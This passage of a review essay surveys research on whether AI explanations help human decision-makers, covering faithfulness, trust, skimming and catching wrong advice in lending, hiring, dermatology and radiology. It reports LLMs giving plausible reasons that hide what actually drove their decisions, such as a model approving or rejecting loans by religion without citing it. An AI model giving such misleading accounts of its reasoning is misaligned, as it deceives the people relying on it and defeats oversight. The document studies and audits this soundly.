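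Rudin's proposed rule allows for this, since it would forbid an unreadable model only where a readable one performs equally well. Some systems offer a partial solution by having an LLM translate a question into code, which a computer then runs. The code does produce the answer, but Young points out that this works only for problems that can be put into code.

The other defence is that an imperfect explanation may still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Five other LLMs then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

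(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, which suggests that its own contain some information an outsider lacks.

So the explanations carry some information, but 5% to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Rudin's objection still applies to cases like this, because nothing in the first explanation showed that it was misleading.

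### Checking the argument and auditing the adviser

Suppose an LLM advises refusing a loan because repayments would take 45% of the applicant's income and she has been in her job for only eight months. The loan officer can check both figures and consider whether they justify refusal. If they do, the officer can accept the argument even if something else produced the LLM's advice.

The officer can't use it to find out whether the LLM relied on something it should have ignored. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about the checklists researchers use to grade medical answers, which verify what a model stated but not why. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones.

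In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application with identical finances, which differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and rejected the other, without citing religion either time. It treated the ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem in the rejection, but accepted the same ratio in the approval because the applicant was otherwise creditworthy. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would have found correct figures and a reasonable argument. Checking the argument is therefore a weak safeguard in decisions like this, where the same facts can support either conclusion.

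To find an influence that the stated reasons leave out, an auditor has to change one detail at a time across many cases. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this for seven LLMs. One LLM suggested details that might matter and wrote the paired applications, and a statistical test showed whether decisions changed more often in one direction than in the other. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Across lending, hiring and university admissions, the tests also found influences that earlier researchers hadn't looked for, such as how formally an applicant wrote.

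A loan officer who sees a few cases a day would never notice a difference of 3.7 points. The bank could find it by running paired applications before adopting the program and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

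## Do explanations make users trust advice, and do users read them?

An explanation can make people more willing to follow advice whether or not it reflects the system's actual reasoning. As the second section mentioned, physicians ranked explanation as their most important requirement when MYCIN's developers surveyed them. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, begin their account of the survey with the reasons others had given for doctors' scepticism about computers: inconvenient systems, benefits that might not justify the cost, and doctors' fear that decision aids threatened their jobs and professional standing.

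A questionnaire can't show whether doctors would stop to read an explanation while a patient waits, or whether reading it would make them trust the program more. Researchers have since tested both questions by giving people advice and observing what they do.

### What persuaded the users of expert systems

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered trace explanations, justifications and descriptions of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This fits Clancey's experience of teaching with MYCIN's traces.

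Ye and Johnson studied only twenty auditors, but they expected the result to carry over to other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. In those fields, acceptance is a particularly poor guide to the quality of the advice, because nobody can easily check whether the justification someone accepted was sound.

Justifications can also improve users' opinion of unrelated aspects of a system. In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, they affected how easy users thought the system was to use, although they did not change how easy it actually was. High ratings of an explained system may therefore partly reflect a general good impression. The paper also found differences between explanations that appeared automatically and those that users had to call up, and concluded that even a single keystroke may affect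 whether users look at an explanation.

Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the research on explanations in 1999, and Darlington cites them for the claim that explanations lead people to follow an expert system's recommendations more closely. Gregor and Benbasat found that users want explanations when something looks wrong, when they are trying to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge for the task. Users won't seek an explanation if getting it takes too much effort, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically wherever this would be unobtrusive. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues report in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that earlier research had shown that expertise affects both which explanations people choose and why they seek them.

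### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Many LLMs already write out their reasoning, so a company can show it to users at almost no cost. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how seeing this reasoning affects people who have information that the AI lacks.

In one experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants saw scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and they had ten past hiring decisions to learn from. They decided alone, saw a recommendation from the LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

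For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a personality fit score, which represented what a manager might learn by meeting someone in person. This score had more weight than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answers. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have the personality fit score.

One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three such lines.

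| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, without the fit score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, with the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the fit score (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues call the agreement "trust", although it is closer to what the first section called reliance. All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had the extra score, but agreement fell by only about 9 percentage points in the groups that saw reasoning, compared with 11.5 in the group that didn't. The groups that saw reasoning also benefited less from the score. Similarly, a loan officer who has read the AI's careful analysis of an applicant's present income might give too little weight to hearing from the applicant that she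 starts a better-paid job next month.

Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning. People may have responded to the mere presence of reasoning, or the first line may have contained everything they found convincing.

The crowding-out effect is fairly small, and part of it arises because the groups that saw the AI's reasoning started from a higher level and had less to gain. The gain in the table is accuracy with the fit score minus accuracy without it. Without the score, the AI was better at the task than the participants were, so seeing its reasoning and agreeing with it more often made them slightly more accurate. Participants also never found out which of their decisions were right. A real recruiter who saw how new employees turned out might learn to give personality fit more weight.

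### Does a more persuasive explanation persuade more?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that people did not rely on an AI more as its explanations became more persuasive, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. They gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o about whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a narrative explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language.

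People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral narrative than with none. The persuasive narrative also increased reliance, but not statistically significantly, and reliance declined with the extreme one, perhaps because people didn't find it convincing. People also took longer with the extreme narratives, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen.

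Accuracy did not change significantly, even though the predictions were right about 70% of the time and people who follow such an adviser more often would normally get more answers right. This is apparently because reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. Marusich and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs retesting. It may also depend on the task, since *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that LLM explanations helped people with both right and wrong advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

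A single sentence can influence users more than an error in the reasoning does. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people an LLM's answers to factual questions, with rationales that were either sound or contained a planted flaw. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The LLM correctly answered no, but the flawed rationale began by placing Miami in California. Participants accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one.

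Some rationales also ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", and others with an expression of doubt. Participants accepted 96% of answers after the confident sentence and 84% after the doubtful one. Neither ending indicated whether the rationale was sound, because the researchers had attached both to sound and flawed rationales.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) also tested explanations written for a different case. They used two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The models estimated how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use would be, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

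| What the models received | Accuracy | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figures only, including SHAP values | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Figures and a prose explanation of the forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Figures and a prose explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Confidence rose slightly with both explanations, although the increase for the mismatched one was not quite significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. They suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent writing than the models were. That is plausible, but people might also notice that the explanation was about the wrong week, so an experiment with people is needed to find out.

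Most of the human participants in these experiments were online workers paid small amounts to make decisions about strangers. Professionals may read more critically, but experience doesn't seem to stop them from being persuaded. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, who also found the AI's explained recommendations persuasive.

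### Do people read explanations?

Some of these experiments took steps to make participants read the explanations, which ordinary users can ignore. Chen and colleagues displayed the reasoning word by word. Marusich and colleagues did the same, and did not let participants answer until all the text had appeared.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered how often this happens while trying to compare ways of presenting explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They had assumed that participants would read the explanations. They analysed data from 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice.

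Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, to check who was taking the task seriously. Of the participants who were shown it, 87% missed it. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. It was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, so participants had little reason to read closely.

The timings are better evidence. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They also made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them. This difference is what we would expect from Gregor and Benbasat's review, since disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong.

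Skimming did not obviously hurt the results. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds. This doesn't mean that reading made people less accurate, because they probably spent longer on harder cases. The accuracy of the quick choices does show that many cases needed little thought.

The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants saw the important facts highlighted in the student's data, while others got the same information as a bar chart or text. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and about 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting made no significant difference. These estimates are rough, with a plausible range of about 2 to 22 for text, and text had much less effect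 on people who had experience with AI. Still, participants responded differently to the same reasons in different formats, so the content of the reasons can't have been all that persuaded them.

An explanation that people do read may distract them from something more useful. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the fact-checking experiment whose trust scores appeared in the first section. The 208 participants looked at eight claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could click to open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on. One group saw just the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. The other groups also saw an explanation of either the verdict or why the AI was uncertain.

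The explanations were rated as helpful by participants, but they had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, how confident people were, or how much they trusted the AI. Fewer people opened all the documents in the two groups with explanations (55% and 57%) than in the group without them (83%).

Reading only the summary could be a sensible way to save time, but readers who don't open the original documents can't tell whether it leaves out an important sentence.

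Participants may have opened so many documents because they were on the same screen as the claim. Warren and colleagues note that only about 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that offered links to outside websites. The researchers had also found in a trial run that people who only had to decide whether a claim was true tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. They changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, partly to get people to look at the explanations.

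*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar shift in attention by tracking people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on nurses' schedules. They looked more at the explanation and less at the schedule they had to judge. Participants welcomed the explanations, and several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice participants accepted or how confident they were.

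### Choosing not to see the reasons

People sometimes skip explanations because they have a reason not to want to know, and not only to save effort. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. In the main experiment, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they divided a loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk assessments, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

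Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar that depended on whether the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's research summary *Preference for explainable AI*, those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Participants on the repayment bonus had a financial reason to avoid the explanation. It could reveal that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or not white, and participants who learned this were more likely to override its recommendation. Overriding it might be fairer, but it could cost them their bonus. Chan calls their behaviour wilful ignorance, and tested this interpretation by replacing the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. If the people on the repayment bonus had simply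 disliked reading, they would have avoided the arbitrary details as well.

However, the bonus accounts for only a small part of the avoidance, since more than half of participants declined the explanation and the difference was only 8.8 points.

Chan's other experiment suggests a more innocent reason, which is that people don't realise when an explanation would help them. Participants considered a high-risk borrower, as labelled by the AI, who had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether this gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

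This information lowered the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation by 25.6%, although it should have made the explanation worth more. If the gap caused the label, the AI had misread a harmless fact and participants could disregard its warning. If something else caused the label, the warning still applied. They needed the explanation to tell which was true. The amount they were willing to pay rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this logic.

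They seem to have thought their own information replaced the explanation, but they needed both. Chen's hiring managers had the opposite problem, since they saw the AI's reasoning and gave too little weight to what they knew themselves. People apparently find it hard to combine the two, whichever comes first.

### Is an explanation on request enough?

MYCIN gave its reasons when a doctor typed WHY, and the argument from responsibility in the second section supports only explanations on request. Some of the evidence also favours explaining on request. People pay most attention when the advice contradicts what they already think, which is also when reasons are most likely to change a decision.

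Suppose the loan officer from the first section asks for reasons only when the program's advice differs from the officer's own first judgement, which happened in 28 of 100 cases. The officer would then see no reasons for the other 72 cases, which include 7 of the program's 20 mistakes. In all 7, the officer had made the same mistake. The officer would have to read 72 more explanations for a chance of catching those errors, so skipping them does not seem lazy.

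The bank could display every explanation automatically. Sun and colleagues compared rationales that appeared at once, after a short delay, or behind a button, and found no significant difference in trust or in how often people accepted the answers. But each group had only 22 or 23 people, so they could easily have missed a difference. Automatic display also has drawbacks, since Chen's participants neglected their own knowledge and Warren's opened fewer documents. Whether it is still worthwhile depends mainly on whether people who read explanations catch more wrong advice, the subject of the next section.

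Explanation on request is easiest to defend when the person who can ask for it also bears the consequences. Someone who uses a program to choose an investment can decide how much checking the advice is worth. In a bank, the applicant bears the consequences if the loan officer doesn't ask. An officer whose bonus depends on repayment has the same reason as Chan's participants not to open the explanation, and may also fail to see that it would help.

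The button could even make matters worse for the officer. If a refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the bank can more easily blame an officer who chose not to read the reasons than one who had no way to see them. Blaming the officer doesn't help the applicant who was refused, so a bank that wants explanations to protect applicants needs someone with no stake in the decision to read a sample of them, including those for recommendations the officer had no reason to question.

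## Do explanations help users catch wrong advice?

On average, people make slightly better decisions with explained advice than with unexplained advice. But people can improve just by following a good adviser more often, so better accuracy doesn't show that they catch more of its mistakes. Studies that look separately at cases where the advice was wrong have mostly had discouraging results.

### The average across many experiments

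*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study gave people decisions with a right answer and measured the share they got right. Most of the explanations were post hoc. Some listed the inputs that mattered most, as SHAP does. Others showed similar past cases or described a small change to the inputs that would have altered the advice.

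Raw scores from such different tasks are hard to compare, so Haag converted them to standardised differences. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose loan officers who see explanations get 76% of decisions right on average, and officers who see only the recommendation get 75%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the standardised difference is 1/10, or 0.1.

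| Comparison | Standardised difference | Gain in percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| The same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.5 |
| The same, studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| The same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 |

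Explained advice was clearly better than no advice, but that comparison measures the combined effect of the AI's predictions and the explanations. Compared with unexplained advice, the advantage was only 0.09. A randomly chosen person who received explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person who received only the advice about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean that explanations made no difference.

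Even 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups and whether they had dropped many participants from the analysis. The studies with the highest risk of bias reported the largest benefits. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

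The type of explanation also made no significant difference. Listing the important inputs had a small benefit (0.11), but the estimates for showing similar cases (0.07) and showing changes that would alter the advice (−0.02) were too uncertain to rank the three types. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, although researchers have often compared types without considering fit.

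These averages mix right and wrong advice, and most of the studies reported too little for Haag to test whether the AI's accuracy mattered. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates the two. Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

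Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone set a harder test in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Across 106 experiments, they compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, and explanations did not significantly change this. (A later section returns to these experiments to ask whether feedback matters.)

The loan example shows why this test is harder. With the better program, the officer's checking lowered accuracy from 95% to about 92%. An explanation that raised it to 93% would count as a success in Haag's analysis, but the bank would still do better by letting the program decide.

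### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few large experiments that report results for right and wrong advice separately. In it, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs, both with and without an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

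Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how confident it was. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a prose explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to people's accuracy.

| What people saw with the verdict | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
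| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM explanations helped the most overall but also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same two figures, rounded to 13% and 21%, for the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

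Compared with the bare verdict, an LLM explanation added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. Explanations still did better overall, as the last column shows, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the bare verdict would be better once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

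The overall figure also weights all mistakes equally. Most of the improvement with the AI's help was in recognising harmless moles, which spares people a worrying trip to the doctor. But someone who wrongly accepts that a melanoma is harmless may not go to the doctor.

The LLM seldom invented features in the photograph. More often, it cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, and a person who has just read about it may look at the photograph again and see it.

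Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, people followed it more readily with an LLM explanation than with a heat map or similar images, and this difference was more noticeable for explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. Lay people were therefore apparently not responding to the quality of the reasons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the LLM to sound confident, so a more hesitant explanation might have done less harm.

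### Did the doctors resist?

The 153 primary care physicians in the experiment had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With help from the AI, which was right about 79% of the time, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the wrong advice by relying on their own training. Zewe also reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead the clinicians.

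The accuracy figures don't fully support this conclusion. A physician whose own diagnosis was wrong could switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate. Because the physicians' first diagnoses were wrong almost nine times in ten, wrong advice could lower their accuracy only a little, and it could lower the accuracy of the lay people, who were right about 70% of the time on their own, much more.

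A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that experience offers some protection against wrong advice.

Xu and colleagues also counted how many people were "deferential", meaning that they were correct only in cases where the AI was correct too. More students than physicians met this definition. But somebody who ignored the AI completely would also meet it if they couldn't diagnose the two or three conditions that the AI got wrong. The measure therefore partly reflects skill, which also weakens the finding that deferential people had been less accurate without the AI.

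Physicians gained the most from the prediction alone and the least from the LLM explanations. The 8.1-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant, so it is too early to tell hospitals to remove explanations. Physicians also became less independent when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. The increase in the share of deferential physicians was largest with an LLM explanation, at 19 percentage points.

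The LLM explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI. This is useful even if it doesn't change the diagnosis, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can send the patient to a dermatologist.

Dermatologists may gain more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% on average with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. The score is the average of the rates for catching melanomas and for clearing harmless moles. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Each dermatologist worked under both conditions, a design that Haag excluded because practice under one condition can affect performance under the other. The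 averages also don't show whether the gain came from catching the AI's errors.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, and they typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

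The researchers divided them into four groups of between 23 and 30. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- The standard output gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The step-by-step format gave a diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it.
- The ranked list gave five possible diagnoses with a short argument about each.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output. The 7.2-point difference is much larger than expected from Haag's average, but it is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

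Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists work out when to follow the LLM and when to overrule it. The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the LLM. Most of the entries are ranges because the rates depended on whether the LLM's explanation was correct.

| | Standard output | Step-by-step reasoning | Ranked list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM's own accuracy | 75% | 80% | 65% (first diagnosis) |
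| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

Radiologists rejected an LLM's wrong diagnoses no more often when it showed step-by-step reasoning than when it gave its standard output. They followed about three in ten of the wrong diagnoses either way. They did better with the reasoning because they followed correct diagnoses more often, and because the LLM was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning.

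The step-by-step version of the LLM got one more case right out of 20, which by a rough calculation could account for anything from 1 to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When the LLM was wrong, about 30% of radiologists followed its diagnosis, so at most 70% could have been right. The share could have been nearly zero if those who rejected the LLM's diagnosis seldom found the right one themselves. With a correct diagnosis from the LLM, radiologists' accuracy would rise to about 90%. That is a gain of 20 to 90 points on one case, or 1 to 4.5 points averaged over 20.

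After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the LLM was right, the step-by-step group still did better. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this removes the cases where the LLM's help made the biggest difference, and with so few cases left a real benefit would be easy to miss.

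The standard output also included some explanation. It averaged 63 words, and the example in the paper mentions the mass in the patient's eye and the signs that cancer had spread before naming the disease. So the comparison was partly between long and short explanations.

More explanation isn't always safer. The ranked list was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning and gave a reason for or against every option, yet when its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors choose from it instead of thinking of a sixth possibility.

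The step-by-step explanations improved the radiologists' decisions, but even with the best format, the radiologists were less accurate than the LLM working alone. This fits Vaccaro's finding.

### Screening ideas for a prize

Somebody can eventually confirm the right diagnosis, but in other work, such as choosing which projects to fund, experts may disagree about the right answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran an experiment on such decisions with MIT Solve, which funds projects with social benefits. The 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition, deciding which were good enough to go on to the next round.

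Some evaluators worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, either alone or with a narrative explanation. In this first draft, evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. The narratives made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or rejecting it on objective grounds. When it recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a narrative.

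The team has since changed its conclusion about decision quality. In the next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, and adding narratives to the recommendations brought no further improvement. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), the latest version finds that bare recommendations improved decisions, but people who also saw a narrative did no better than people without AI.

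This change between versions of the same experiment suggests that the result depends on how the researchers analysed the data. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, narratives made people more compliant and did not improve on bare recommendations, so these findings are safer to rely on.

The extra compliance among evaluators who saw narratives was mainly with advice to reject, so they let through fewer weak entries but also turned down more good ones. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the latest version, reports that overall agreement with GPT-4 was about 75% in both AI groups, compared with 54% among people who never saw its recommendations. Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that the narratives reduced "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly overrules the AI, because people read the persuasive text instead of checking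 for themselves.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on the consequences of each mistake. A weak entry that passes the first round can still be rejected in the next, but a good entry that fails is out of the competition. A bank looking for fraud might prefer the more cautious pattern, since it can follow up a false suspicion with a phone call.

"Good" here means that a panel of four experts thought the entry should go through. Nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded, and the panel and GPT-4 might both reject an unconventional idea. The experiment therefore measures whether explanations bring people closer to expert opinion, which is a reasonable aim for a first screening, but it doesn't measure whether they help people choose projects that will succeed.

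### Does expertise protect people?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) note that when explanations fail to help, researchers often blame users who know too little about AI, explanations that are too complex or misleading, or both. The dermatology experiment suggests that knowledge of the subject matters too. Its lead author, quoted by Columbia DBMI, said an expert can evaluate an explanation "against an existing body of knowledge". For a less experienced person, the explanation may become part of the evidence. Similarly, in Swartout's digitalis example, only a reader with medical knowledge would notice what the explanation had left out.

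But expertise did not always protect people from wrong advice. The radiologists had long careers, and they still followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses with the two better formats and well over half with the ranked list. In the first draft of the screening experiment, narratives affected the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners in the same way.

These experiments use the word "expert" to mean different things. Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. These people know what the organisation is looking for, but not necessarily whether a cheap blood test would work in a rural clinic. A dermatologist who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can check by looking at it, but even an experienced screener has no equivalent way to test the claim that a project is unlikely to spread beyond one region.

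Expertise can also make an explanation unnecessary, because a specialist who can diagnose a rash at a glance needs only to notice that the AI disagrees. Explanations should help most when people know enough to check a reason but would find it slow or difficult to reach the answer themselves.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain by checking. Following the advice unchecked can therefore be a sensible choice, and an explanation will change that choice only if it makes checking easier. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argued that an explanation helps people outperform an AI only if it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that few explanations do.

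The 3-SAT puzzles from an earlier section are an extreme case of a task that is easier to check than to solve. Finding a setting that satisfies every rule may be impractically slow, but anyone can check a proposed setting by going through the rules.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Some explanations drew the route, which a person can easily check by following the line to see whether it goes through a wall. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in large mazes, which are slow to solve by eye. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer almost as quickly without them. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for the right answer.

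A calculation for the loan officer shows how these costs interact. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs the bank £300 on average and the program is right 95% of the time. Each recommendation then carries an expected loss of £15, and the officer has three ways of dealing with it besides simply accepting it:

| What the officer does | Time and its cost | Errors caught | Average saving |
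| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assesses the application from scratch | 30 minutes, £15 | 80% | £12 |
| Compares the figures in a trace with the file | 4 minutes, £2 | 40% | £6 |
| Reads a fluent narrative and checks nothing | 4 minutes, £2 | None | £0 |

Assessing every application from scratch catches the most errors but costs more than it saves. An officer who accepts the advice unchecked is therefore not being careless. The trace changes the best choice because it identifies the few figures worth comparing. The narrative takes just as long to read and leaves the officer no better able to find a mistake. (The calculation leaves out right advice that the officer wrongly rejects, which the break-even condition takes into account.)

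The account explains much of what happened in the other experiments. Checking whether a mole's two halves match closely enough to be harmless takes much the same skill as judging the mole itself, so the LLM's explanation gave lay people a reason to agree with it but no easier way to test its advice. Explanations did help with wrong advice on the LSAT questions mentioned in the previous section. Those questions contain everything a reader needs, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text.

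The screening experiment fits as well. Narratives raised compliance only when GPT-4's objections were subjective. If GPT-4 objects that an entry has no working prototype, for instance, an evaluator can look for one in the application. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen a narrative. This correlation doesn't show that clicking led them to overrule GPT-4, since people who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more to find support for their view.

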